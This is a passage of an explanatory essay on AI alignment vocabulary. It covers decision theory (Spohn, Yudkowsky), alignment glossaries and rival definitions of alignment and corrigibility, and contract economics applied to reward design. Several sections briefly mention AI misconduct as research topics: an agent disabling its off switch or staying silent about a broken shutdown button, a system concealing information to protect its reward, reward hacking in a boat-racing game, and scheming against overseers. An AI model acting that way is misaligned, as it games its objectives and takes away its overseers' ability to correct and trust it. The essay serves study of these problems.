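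Spohn made the decision itself the common cause. In his graph, arrows run from the decision to both the act of taking the boxes and the prediction, and from each of those to the money. The decision is a state of mind that exists before the act, and the predictor can detect it. A firm decision to take one box therefore causes the predictor to put in the million, by an ordinary causal route.

To compare acts, Spohn simplifies the graph by deleting the decision node, which leaves an arrow from the act to the earlier prediction. The arrow means only that the two share a cause, not that the act changes the past. With the arrow in place, taking one box is the better choice. Spohn allows such arrows only when the decision is the common cause. If a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless, then someone with the desire may as well smoke. If the desire itself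 causes cancer, a rational person would not have the desire and would not smoke.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, starts from two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor in both, but you haven't worked out the answer. Someone tells you it is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you give each a probability of 50%. You expect the two displays always to agree, whereas if they were independent you would expect them to disagree half the time. A common physical cause, such as the factory that made them, can't explain this expectation, because you already know the physical state of both machines. You are uncertain only about the arithmetic. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node to the causal graph for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display.

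He treats decisions in the same way. If Andy is a mind running on a computer, the predictor can copy him soon after 7 a.m., watch what the copy chooses, and fill the opaque box or leave it empty before Andy makes his own choice at 8 a.m. In the graph, Andy's state at 7 a.m. has arrows to the copy's choice and to his own. A separate node, for the output of the computation that he and the copy both carry out, also has arrows to both choices. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* describes Andy's act and the predictor's earlier act as descendants of this output, so when Andy considers a different output, he must change both acts. He then compares a million dollars with a thousand and takes one box.

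| Account | What connects the choice and the prediction | Boxes to take |
|---|---|---|
| Standard causal decision theory | no arrow | both |
| Eells | an unknown factor behind the decision | both |
| Spohn | the decision, as an earlier state of mind | one |
| Yudkowsky | the output of a shared computation | one |

### How far the pairing holds

According to Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky's and Spohn's theories both add a node for the agent's decision process, cut that node off from its earlier causes, and choose the value with the highest expected utility. The added node is a striking similarity, but Yudkowsky objected that his theory doesn't cut anything. Once you have observed an algorithm but not its output, the algorithm's earlier causes give you no further information about the output. Muehlhauser amended the entry to say that the theories cut or "screen off" the earlier causes. The original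 wording doesn't quite fit Spohn's theory either, since he deletes the decision node and makes his cut at the act.

A bigger difference is what the node stands for. Yudkowsky's stands for a mathematical fact, which has no date, while Spohn's stands for an event in someone's mind, which has to happen before the prediction in order to cause it. Spohn admits that this is awkward, because people in the story start deliberating only when they are standing in front of the boxes. He suggests that they may have been committed to one box all along and discover this by deliberating, just as you may believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered the matter. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

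The substitution test shows that Yudkowsky's and Spohn's theories are partial equivalents. Suppose Andy is truly undecided at 8 a.m., when the predictor copies him and works out his choice from scratch. On Yudkowsky's theory he should take one box, because the copy goes through the same reasoning. On Spohn's theory his decision comes too late to cause the prediction, so the standard graph applies and he should take both.

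The old name did carry an assumption. Spohn calls his theory causal because every arrow in his full graph is an ordinary cause, and that is why he needs the early commitment. The name "causal decision theory" can also mislead here, since most readers would expect the theory to recommend taking both boxes. But a philosopher can drop the assumption without leaving the academic debate. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb’s Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also concludes in favor of taking one box, by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal graph.

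Dropping it also has a drawback. Yudkowsky thought causal graphs were poorly suited to uncertainty about mathematics. When a predictor only approximates Andy's reasoning, he draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction, and he calls his reasons for this somewhat ad hoc.

### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, uses these payoffs, with Ann's first:

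| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann gets one more by defecting, whatever Bob does, and the same is true of Bob. Mutual defection is therefore the only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

In Spohn's *dependency equilibrium*, the players' choices may be correlated. Each player considers how the other is likely to act given each of her own possible choices, and takes only actions with the highest resulting expected payoff. Suppose Ann believes there is a probability p that Bob will make the same choice as she does. Her expected payoff is 2p if she cooperates and p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3, or 3 − 2p, if she defects, so cooperating is better when p is above 3/4. At exactly 3/4, both have an expected payoff of 1.5, and she can rationally do either.

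Mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium, but so is mutual defection, since every Nash equilibrium is one. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) proves that games of this type have infinitely many dependency equilibria that are better for both players than mutual defection.

Spohn first had the idea in 1982 but dismissed it because it seemed to require each choice to cause the other. *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (Spohn 2003) removed this difficulty with the common-cause graph he also used for Newcomb's problem. The players' decisions can be causally entangled before either of them acts. Cooperation can then be rational, but this gives Ann no reason to believe that her decision and Bob's are entangled. The first commenter under Muehlhauser's list similarly thought Spohn lacked a good argument for cooperating because he did not think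 of a decision as an algorithm, or of two runs of one algorithm as logically correlated.

Timeless decision theory gives Ann a reason to cooperate if she and Bob carry out the same computation. The output of that computation determines both choices, so she compares only two outcomes, mutual cooperation, worth 2 to her, and mutual defection, worth 1. She has no such reason if Bob's reasoning is unrelated to hers.

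The symmetry argument itself is older. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) traces it to Anatol Rapoport and, independently, Douglas Hofstadter. It also reports the game theorist Ken Binmore's objection that the argument works only if one rules out the outcomes in which the players choose differently, which in effect turns two decisions into a collective one. Yudkowsky can justify ruling them out when the players are exact copies, but the justification is weaker for two people who merely think alike.

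In his reply to Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky called Hofstadter's idea an informal forerunner of his theory, but said that people who favored cooperation without being able to formalize why had not invented the theory before him. This is a reasonable answer about Hofstadter but a less convincing one about Spohn, who had published a formal equilibrium concept with a causal graph.

The two lines of work did lead to different findings. Mathematicians now study the geometry of Spohn's dependency equilibria. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) places Nash equilibria at one extreme, where players act independently, and dependency equilibria at the other, where they collaborate completely. It examines the cases in between, in which some players act together and others alone.

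Yudkowsky's line of work turned to artificial agents. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) looked for an ideal decision procedure that such agents could approximate. They explored *logical counterfactuals*, questions about what would follow if a computation's output were different from its actual one. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) continued this work in *Functional Decision Theory*, which proposed a newer theory. However, progress did not require the separation. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) uses Spohn's equilibria to model the kind of cooperation that Hofstadter had defended.

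### Finite factored sets

A dispute about causality in the replies to Casper was harder to settle. One reader suggested that *finite factored sets*, a framework that MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant introduced in 2021, reinvented *causal representation learning*, the search for causal variables in raw data such as video pixels.

In Judea Pearl's standard approach, researchers start with a list of variables and ask which arrows between them fit the data. Garrabrant starts with the set of all possible states of the world and counts any way of sorting those states into groups as a variable. Some variables serve as *factors*, chosen so that each combination of their values picks out exactly one state. One variable comes before another if the factors that determine the first are only some of those that determine the second.

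For example, suppose someone sends one bit down a noisy line every day. The bit is 1 on 20% of days and 0 on the rest, and the line flips it 10% of the time, whichever value it has. A is the bit sent, and B is the bit received.

| A | B | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 72% |
| 0 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 1 | 18% |

If we know only these probabilities and test only whether A and B are independent, we can't tell which came first. We can tell if we add a variable for whether A and B differ. They differ 10% of the time whether A is 0 or 1, so the new variable is independent of A. It isn't independent of B, because they differ about 3% of the time when B is 0 and about 31% when B is 1. We can therefore use A and the new variable as our factors. A came first because it depends only on itself, while B depends on both factors.

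The critic cited a 2021 survey of causal representation learning by Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues, and thought the wider field was making faster progress on Garrabrant's goals. A defender asked for a specific page where the survey covered finite factored sets. The critic gave none, and explained that the two were different approaches to the question of how to study causes when nobody has supplied the variables. The defender replied that the survey raised this question without answering it, and that Garrabrant had knowingly extended Pearl's work, but agreed that alignment researchers were insular and often reinvented things.

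"Causal representation learning" can't be substituted for "finite factored sets", because the first is a research problem and the second is a kind of mathematical object. The older term would also imply that someone is training a model on data, which Garrabrant's definitions don't require. Few methods carry over directly. A technique for extracting variables from video isn't a way to prove theorems about sorting a finite set, and those theorems don't provide a procedure for training a network.

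The critic's stronger argument was that people who don't know what hundreds of others have tried are unlikely to produce something new. Posts about finite factored sets, the critic added, did not seem to mention the literature on causal representation learning. For example, causal discovery researchers were already using the noisy line's asymmetry under the name *additive noise models*. If the noise is independent of A but not of B, they infer that A is the cause. Garrabrant's framework also applies to variables that don't involve added noise, but a reader who knew only his term could easily mistake this inference for a new one.

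## The case for fixing definitions inside the field

Casper wanted researchers to pair their terms with older ones, and Yudkowsky warned that such pairings mislead readers. Both arguments assume that alignment terms have settled meanings, but many don't. A third view is that alignment researchers should first agree on what their own words mean, whatever other fields call the same things. Several groups have written glossaries, each for a different kind of reader.

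### Glossaries and their readers

Arbital was a website meant to succeed Wikipedia, and it published a good deal about AI alignment before its makers discontinued it in 2017. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the team behind the forum LessWrong later worked with MIRI to move the public pages there. Arbital's *Glossary (Value Alignment Theory)* is for alignment terms that readers could mistake for ordinary English, such as "value". A phrase that already looks technical gets its own page and needs no glossary entry.

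Arbital's *Linguistic conventions in value alignment* goes further and separates five things that people might mean when they talk about what an AI is supposed to want. Suppose some programmers tell an AI to make people smile:

| Sense | In this example | Words reserved for it |
|---|---|---|
| A. what the programmers said they wanted | smiles | desire |
| B. what they meant | happy people | intended goal, desire, preference |
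| C. what they should want | whatever is good for people | value |
| D. what the AI explicitly prefers | a high count from its smile detector | preference, utility |
| E. what running the AI tends to bring about | photographs of smiles everywhere | optimization target, utility |

"Goal" can still mean any of the five. "Utility" comes from economics, but Arbital stresses that the word doesn't imply anything good: for an AI that prefers paperclips, more paperclips means more utility. A machine learning researcher could still misread "value", which in reinforcement learning means expected total reward, even if the reward is points in a video game. The table also has no row for the objective designers train a system on. Both outer and inner alignment refer to that objective, but Hubinger and colleagues coined those terms two years after Arbital closed.

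AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* serves readers of a research project on the future of AI. About 30 of its roughly 70 entries cite Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Of these glossaries, only this one pairs an alignment problem with the economists' principal-agent problem. Its "first" principal-agent problem is the familiar one of getting an employee to fulfill a sponsor's wishes, and its "second" is getting an AI to fulfill its developer's wishes.

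Forecasters have a more practical need for definitions, because they can't score a prediction that self-driving cars will be common by 2030 without knowing what counts as a self-driving car. The AI Forecasting Dictionary, which the company Parallel introduced in *Scalable, collaborative resolution standards* (2019), supplies definitions that many questions can share. By default, it defines a "self driving car" as one that can handle every road and condition that a human driver can.

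Definitions may improve over time, but a forecaster has to know which question they are answering. Parallel's *Guidelines* therefore use version numbers, as software does. A question writer tags the question with the number of the release they used, and uses a caret to mark any word they use in a different sense. Each entry should give examples and non-examples as well as a definition.

Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber created the dictionary with users of the forecasting platform Metaculus. Parallel says it only wanted each definition to capture some natural category that forecasters could use, and was not trying to establish a consensus among AI researchers or find the "one true definition" of anything.

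Learners write glossaries too. In 2026, a student preparing for a written test in AI safety compiled one with plain explanations and key papers for each term, and submitted it to LessWrong.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives policymakers a glossary of more than 100 terms. Nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations advised on the report. Several entries come from safety engineering, including "safety case", a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. The glossary also distinguishes two uses of "systemic risks". In the report, the term means risks that come from the way AI changes behavior and institutions, whereas the European Union's AI Act uses it for risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

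### Terms that Parallel did not recommend

Parallel's *Dictionary v0.3.0* recommends 24 terms and separately defines 11 that it doesn't recommend, including "alignment", "corrigibility" and "value learning". Parallel wanted to show when groups use a term differently or many people find it unclear, so that question writers could choose a specific definition or avoid the word. Parallel doesn't give a separate reason for each of the 11, but the entries make the difficulties fairly clear.

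"Alignment" has two definitions. Under the first, an aligned system acts safely and consistently with general human values, and continues to do so however much it scales or its circumstances change. Under the second, it acts safely according to a specific set of goals, and provably continues to do so. A system proven to always serve one company's goals could meet the second definition and fail the first. Parallel adds that it is unclear whether the first kind is possible and what sort of proof would establish either kind. Looking up the words in the definitions doesn't help much, because "safe", "scaling" and "general human values" are on the same list as "alignment".

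"Corrigibility" has the same problems. Parallel defines it as a property of a system whose objective keeps it from modifying its own objective function in ways that undermine alignment. A forecaster would have to choose a sense of "alignment" before deciding whether any system was corrigible. The definition also leaves out the programmers, so an agent that disabled its off switch without changing its objective could satisfy it, although the founding paper on corrigibility treats this as a standard failure.

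Two glossaries define "value learning" differently. Parallel uses it for any process by which a system inductively learns the goals it will pursue, and notes that the term doesn't imply success, so a system that learned terrible goals would still count. AI Impacts defines it as an approach in which the AI learns the values that humans want it to pursue. Two forecasters using different glossaries could look at the same system and disagree about whether value learning had happened.

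Parallel's *Open Problems* considers four ways to deal with "big, vague, important terms", using artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the example:

- number the meanings, as AGI.d1, AGI.d2 and so on
- choose a single definition
- replace the term with several narrower ones
- arrange general and specific meanings in a tree, as programmers do with classes of objects

Some terms have parameters. One definition of high-level machine intelligence requires a computer to outperform the median worker in 95% of occupations, with at most six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Any of those numbers could be different, so the dictionary could let writers supply their own, as in HLMI(0.95, 6, 10000).

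Parallel left these questions open. The latest release on its site is still version 0.3.0, and Parallel describes that version as not yet stable.

### The five coinages

These glossaries do little to fix the five coinages introduced at the start.

| Coinage | Where it has a definition | Academic equivalent named there | Do the definitions agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| instrumental convergence | AI Impacts | none | only one, taken from Bostrom |
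| corrigibility | Parallel, as not recommended; Arbital, on a page outside its glossary | none | no |
| mesa-optimizer | none | – | – |
| inner alignment | none | – | – |
| outer alignment | none | – | – |

The student's glossary also covers instrumental convergence and corrigibility, but not the other three.

Some of the blanks reflect the age of the sources. Arbital closed before anyone had coined the last three terms, and Parallel released its dictionary in the year they appeared. Bengio and colleagues wrote the 2026 report after the terms appeared, but may have had little need for them because the report defines two failures under plainer names. In "goal misspecification", the stated objective is an imperfect proxy for what the developer wants. In "goal misgeneralisation", a system learns a goal that fits its training data but generalizes incorrectly to new data. These give policymakers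 rough names for failures of outer and inner alignment, two terms that Hubinger defined again in 2020.

Their closest entry to corrigibility is "control", the ability to influence a system's behavior in a desired way, including by halting it. Control is something people have, while corrigibility is a disposition of the system, so people might keep control of an agent that would resist them if it could.

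The informal definitions of corrigibility differ on how helpful an agent has to be. LessWrong's page on corrigibility describes an agent that does not interfere with attempts to correct it. In a stronger form, the agent would also rebuild a destroyed shutdown button, but the page leaves this out of its main definition because designers might prefer the agent to stay passive. The founding paper requires a corrigible agent to repair broken safety measures or at least report the damage, so an agent that notices a broken shutdown button and says nothing meets only the LessWrong definition.

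The student's glossary defines corrigibility as how easily operators can correct a model or shut it down. By that definition, an ordinary chess program is highly corrigible, since it can't stop anyone from closing it. Researchers trying to define corrigibility mathematically have added more versions.

### One word, several meanings

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), in which scientists from many countries survey what safety researchers should work on, warns that the literature contains many definitions of "alignment" and that some are incompatible. It gives a common definition, which covers an AI's goals, values and behavior, and a narrower one, which it describes as the one much current research uses in practice. These two definitions and those in the glossaries differ both in what they take alignment to be and in what a system should be aligned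 with.

| Source | What alignment is | What the system should match |
|---|---|---|
| Arbital | a "great civilizational problem" | whatever makes running it "a good idea" |
| Parallel, first definition | a way of acting | general human values |
| Parallel, second definition | a way of acting | "a specific set of goals" |
| Bengio and colleagues | a "propensity" | "human intentions, values, or norms" |
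| Singapore Consensus, common definition | a "process" | the goals, values and behavior its creators or operators intended |
| Singapore Consensus, working definition | "ensuring that AI behaves as intended" | intended behavior |

The choice between the last two definitions matters for inner alignment. In mazes where every door is red, an agent that learned to reach red things instead of doors behaves as its designers intend, so the working definition gives no reason to call it misaligned until someone paints the doors blue. On the common definition, it was misaligned all along because it had the wrong goal. The working definition is narrower but more practical, because scientists still largely don't know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have.

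Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, explain much of the variety by treating alignment as a relation between two things. To say that x is aligned with y, a writer has to say what x is and what y is. They find three common answers:

- *Task reliability*: an AI's measurable behavior matches what its developers intend.
- *Social judiciousness*: a deployed system, together with the people and institutions around it, does not create or worsen undesirable social trends.
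- *Takeover avoidance*: a future, highly capable system does not optimize for undesirable effects in the real world.

The phrase "AI alignment" has been traced to research on AI takeover around 2016. Academic and industry researchers then took it up for other purposes. For instance, when OpenAI introduced its InstructGPT models in 2022, its researchers described language models as not aligned with their users because the models could be untruthful, toxic or unhelpful.

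If a recommender system maximizes clicks, as its designers want, and also polarizes its audience, it is aligned in the first sense but not the second. The senses differ, and Jha and colleagues argue that they also compete, because work that improves alignment in one sense can set it back in another. For example, reducing a chatbot's tendency to invent facts makes it more reliable and may limit the spread of misinformation. But someone worried about AI takeover may object that a system with a more accurate picture of the world could deceive its overseers more effectively.

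They accept that some projects serve more than one aim. Filtering training data, for example, may help with both takeover avoidance and social judiciousness while doing little harm to task reliability. Conflict between the aims is plausible in particular cases, but they haven't measured how common it is. They propose that researchers find out, for example by testing whether interventions meant to stop a model from inventing facts also increase the abilities it would need for scheming.

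Ambiguity can also affect the law. The EU AI Act refers to alignment with human intent, but according to Jha and colleagues, the Act's discussion of audits does not distinguish the three senses. An auditor who checks a model for demographic bias needs quite different methods from one who checks whether it can copy itself to other computers on its own.

### A private standard or a shared one

Agreement among alignment researchers would not necessarily help anyone else. A glossary could give a word a meaning within the field that conflicts with how it is used elsewhere, which would deepen the isolation Casper complained about.

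"Safety" is an example. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects that AI developers treat a system as safe when it does what it was intended to do. Safety engineers distinguish a system's ordinary requirements from its safety requirements, and they designed their methods with that distinction in mind. If AI researchers borrow the methods without the distinction, the methods may not work as well.

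Parallel's entry for "safe" leans toward the usage the paper criticizes, since its test is whether a system does roughly what its designer or user intended, without significant unwanted side effects. The entry lists a military system that obeys a rogue faction as an unclear case. Bengio and colleagues define a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, including through malicious misuse, so by their definition the rogue faction's system is plainly unsafe.

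The field could avoid the problem by using engineers' terms from the start. The Singapore Consensus organizes the development of safe systems around a traditional sequence: specify what the system should do, validate that this is desirable, design and build the system, and verify that it meets the specification. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces fails at the specification stage, which an engineer can see without learning the term "outer alignment".

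The case for fixing definitions first is that a term must have a stable meaning before anyone can translate it. An economist might think of an employee who follows instructions if "alignment" means task reliability, or of pollution if it means social judiciousness, since a factory can do exactly what its owner wants and still harm the neighbors. Neither answer is wrong, but a translation table with one entry for "alignment" would have to leave one out. Bertsekas could pair "reward" with "cost" because each term had a fixed place in an equation.

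Jha and colleagues make a similar point about two other literatures, AI ethics and AI safety. In a 2025 analysis, Roytburg and Miller found that researchers in each field mostly cite their own community. They suggested ways to unify the two, but Jha and colleagues call those suggestions premature because citation counts can't show whether the two groups want compatible things.

This is a good reason to separate the meanings of a word before translating it, but a weaker reason to wait for the whole field to choose one. Glossaries have rarely produced such agreement. Arbital reserved "value" for what programmers should want, but definitions from the following decade use it for what people do want, or leave the question open. Jha and colleagues ask each author to state what is being aligned and with what, much as a forecaster would specify the parameters in HLMI(0.95, 6, 10000). They don't ask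 for a single definition, and an economist could start work on a paper without one if it stated those two things.

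## Outer alignment, scheming and the economics of contracts

Economists have studied for decades how one person can get another to act in their interest, which they call the principal-agent problem. People translating alignment terms therefore often draw on their work. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls the problem of specifying reward functions "closely related" to the principal-agent problem, and AI Impacts treats alignment as a second form of it.

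### The miner's bonus

In a principal-agent problem, a *principal* delegates a task to an *agent* whose interests differ from the principal's, and the principal can't see everything the agent does or knows. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a mine owner who can't tell how hard a miner works. A good season yields $2,000 of gold and a bad one $500. The chance of a good season is 2/3 if the miner works hard and 1/3 if the miner idles.

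Suppose the miner dislikes working hard as much as losing $30. On a fixed wage the miner gains nothing by working hard, so the owner pays as little as possible and expects $1,000 of gold. If the owner offers a bonus of w dollars after a good season, hard work is worth (2/3)w − 30 to the miner and idling is worth (1/3)w, so the miner has enough reason to work hard once w reaches 90. The owner then expects $1,500 of gold and $60 in bonuses, which leaves $1,440.

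An owner who could watch the miner would pay $30 for hard work and keep $1,470. An owner who can't watch pays $60 on average for the same $30 worth of effort, and economists call the extra $30 an *agency rent*. The rent disappears if the miner buys the season's gold in advance for $1,470. The miner then keeps whatever the mine produces, and so has good reason to work hard. This arrangement, which economists call *selling the firm to the agent*, requires a miner who has $1,470 and doesn't mind the risk of a bad season.

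*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) lists three standard conditions on such contracts. The agent must expect to be no worse off for accepting, the action the principal wants must be the agent's best choice, and payments to the agent can't be negative. Whatever the principal pays comes out of the principal's return.

### Rewards as contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) treats a reward function as a contract. A reward function assigns a value to every action in every state of the world. A *complete contingent contract* would set an employee's pay in the same way and align the employee perfectly with the employer, but nobody can write one. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the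 peas arrive rotten.

Reward functions have similar gaps. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, it learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons for gaps in contracts with reasons for gaps in rewards:

| Contracts | Reward functions |
|---|---|
| people can't think of every contingency | designers can't either, so systems have side effects nobody considered |
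| drafting more terms takes effort | so does engineering a better reward |
| a court couldn't verify some of the facts | no known technique can teach a system some of the goals |
| the parties expect to renegotiate later | designers expect to revise the reward later |
| the parties expect a court to fill the gaps | designers expect a third party to fill them |
| one party conceals what it knows | designers conceal some information from a system, or an advanced system conceals information to protect its reward |

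The last row is the loosest match. Designers don't bargain with a machine over its reward, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield looked for other kinds of strategy. One is a training method that hides from a model whether its data came from a simulation or the real world. This can help the model learn things that hold in both.

Economists assume that gaps in contracts are unavoidable, not drafting errors that someone should have caught, and they look for the best incomplete contract. The analogy suggests that AI researchers should likewise assume that any reward function will be wrong somewhere, and look for the best one under that constraint.

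### The vase

People usually cope well with incomplete contracts. Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and later there is a vase in its path. If its reward depends only on moving boxes, it will knock the vase over. A human mover who is paid per box will walk around the vase, even if the contract doesn't mention it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute the difference between the human mover and the robot to the human's legal and social setting. A mover who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel guilty. Courts and customs add these terms to every contract, as both parties know when they sign, but they don't add them to a robot's reward function.

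Adding a penalty for broken vases wouldn't solve the problem. The boxes might contain medical equipment for trauma patients, in which case nobody would care about a vase unless it was sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that predict what a community would condemn and count that condemnation against an action, rather than machines with the community's norms programmed in. Language models have since learned a great deal about norms from human writing, so they are much better at this prediction than the robots of 2018. But a model can explain why a mover shouldn't break a vase without giving the vase any weight when it plans a route.

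The difference also matters for translation. Incomplete contracts usually work well enough, since most goods arrive in good condition. An economist who treated "incomplete contract" and "misspecified reward" as interchangeable could easily infer, without justification, that misspecified rewards usually work well enough too.

### Two tasks and one measurement

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 what can happen when an employer (the principal) can measure only part of a job. Suppose a worker divides ten hours between two tasks, spending x hours on one the principal can measure and y hours on one the principal can't. The work is worth √(xy) to the principal.

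| Hours on x | Hours on y | Value to the principal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the principal pays for x alone, a worker who cares only about money will spend all ten hours on it. Compared with an even split, the measured result doubles and the value falls from 5 to 0. On a fixed salary, the worker has no reason to favor x and may as well divide the time as asked. This is an argument for paying teachers a salary instead of a bonus for test scores, since a bonus would draw them away from teaching skills, such as creative problem-solving, that tests don't measure well.

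A bonus can still be worthwhile if it gets people to work more. Suppose a salaried worker works only six hours, three on each task, for a value of 3. A small bonus for x might raise the total to ten hours, with eight on x and two on y, for a value of 4. A bonus large enough to draw all ten hours to x would reduce the value to 0. The best bonus is therefore smaller than the one that produces the most x.

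The same arithmetic applies when the worker is a machine, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use self-driving cars as an example. Designers can reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but they can't easily reward it for accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows. So they may do better to reward speed less than they could. Similarly, "get coffee" combines two tasks, getting coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room.

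The damage from a partial measure depends on how the tasks interact. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes effort on the other easier. The worker's two tasks are substitutes because they compete for the same ten hours. If practice at x made y easier, paying for x would do less harm.

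*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmström and Milgrom's result to *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in ways its designers didn't want. The paper's contribution is to apply the result to AI, where researchers can see the structure of a performance measure far more clearly than in most workplaces, and it doesn't claim to offer new economics.

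The remedy is harder to apply than the diagnosis. A teacher on a fixed salary still teaches, perhaps from habit or a sense of duty. An agent that starts with random behavior and gets the same reward whatever it does has no reason to prefer any action. A language model is more like the teacher because it has habits from earlier training, but these create a further complication.

### When the true reward is not the best one

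When developers train a language model on a reward, they usually penalize it for moving too far from the original model, so that it stays fluent. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that under such a penalty, the best reward to give a model may differ from what the user wants.

In their example, a model can give two answers to a political question. It gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With a moderate penalty, training multiplies the old probability of each answer by e raised to the power of its reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the rewards are the user's true values, the calculation is

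> left-leaning: 0.9 × e¹ ≈ 2.45
> neutral: 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74

The neutral answer's share is 0.74 / (2.45 + 0.74), or about 23%. If the developers exaggerate the user's preference and set the rewards at 0 and 3, the neutral answer's share rises to 69%.

| Rewards for left-leaning and neutral | Chance of a neutral answer | User's average value |
|---|---|---|
| no further training | 10% | 1.10 |
| 1 and 2, the true values | 23% | 1.23 |
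| 0 and 3 | 69% | 1.69 |

Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If every reward must lie between 0 and some maximum, the best scheme gives the maximum to all answers above a threshold and 0 to all below it. The threshold equals the average value that the resulting model delivers, which is 1.69 in the example if the maximum is 3. They tested an approximation of the scheme on real language models, with GPT-4 as the judge, and on average the approximation won or tied more than 66% of comparisons against each alternative.

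The exaggerated rewards match the user's values less closely and yet produce a better model, which is awkward for the idea of outer alignment. They still rank the answers correctly, but if there were many possible answers, the best scheme would give the same reward to a good answer and an excellent one.

An economist wouldn't expect a worker's bonus to equal the owner's gain. The mine owner gets the miner to work hard by paying $90 for a good season, which is worth $1,500 more to the owner than a bad one. An optimal contract is whichever one leads to the best result. Outer alignment resembles one particular contract, the sale of the mine to the miner, who then receives exactly the return the owner would have received. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also make this comparison, likening the sale of a firm to a robot to giving the robot the true human utility function. They suggest moving in that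 direction, for example by rewarding a system that tags photographs on a social network partly for the network's size and advertising revenue, and penalizing it for bad publicity.

Wang and colleagues describe their model as conceptually related to contract design but don't explicitly use that field's tools. In both problems, someone sets a reward while anticipating the response, but no theorem came from the similarity here.

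### Where the agent's goals come from

Korinek and Balwit (2022) argue in *Aligned with Whom?* that economics and AI alignment differ mainly in whether they take an agent's goals as given. Economists start with two parties whose goals differ and ask how to provide incentives, while alignment researchers ask how to give an agent the right goals to begin with. For example, a mine owner has to accept that the miner dislikes hard work, whereas an AI designer is supposed to choose the system's goals.

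Korinek and Balwit think the difference is smaller than it looks. An employer who pays a bonus is working around a part of the worker that nobody can reprogram, much as a programmer works around the limits of old software. People also reprogram one another to some extent, as when parents try to instill good goals in their children or military leaders try to inspire their soldiers.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield similarly argue that when a machine's reward differs from what people want, the machine and its designer may each gain when the other loses, although they seem to share the goal the designer chose. They call such systems "weakly strategic", even if the systems can't rewrite their own reward or manipulate anyone.

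The two problems also differ in the role of information. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) points out that in economics, conflicting goals are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. An owner who could see everything could write a contract that got a lazy miner to work. A miner who shares all the owner's goals may still dig in the wrong place if only the owner has seen the survey map. LaCroix argues that for AI, a badly specified objective can cause an alignment problem by itself.

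LaCroix builds a definition of alignment on the principal-agent framework. In this definition, misalignment can come from the system's objective, from information that people lack about the system, or from conflicts among the people it affects. Only the first corresponds to outer alignment, and LaCroix says it does so "roughly".

Substituting "principal-agent problem" for "outer alignment failure" shows that the two terms are not equivalent. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces instead of winning is an outer alignment failure. Its designers can see every move it makes, so an economist would see a badly written contract but no principal-agent problem. An agent that was rewarded correctly but learned to look for red things instead of doors has a goal of its own. An economist would recognize this sort of agent, but alignment researchers count it as a failure of inner alignment.

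### Hidden actions and hidden types

Economists distinguish two kinds of hidden information. *Moral hazard* arises when the principal can't see what the agent does after they make a deal, as in the mine. *Adverse selection* arises when the agent knows something about itself before the deal that the principal doesn't. For instance, the seller of a used car knows whether it is defective. Buyers who can't tell will pay only for average quality, so people with good cars stop selling them and the average gets worse.

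*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) asks whether AI has the same problems, given that it seems odd to call technology lazy or selfish. It gives two reasons why a system that does its best may still be misaligned: people find it hard to communicate their goals fully, and a system inherits goals from several sources that may contradict one another. Neither reason involves a dislike of effort, which is the only cause of the miner's misalignment.

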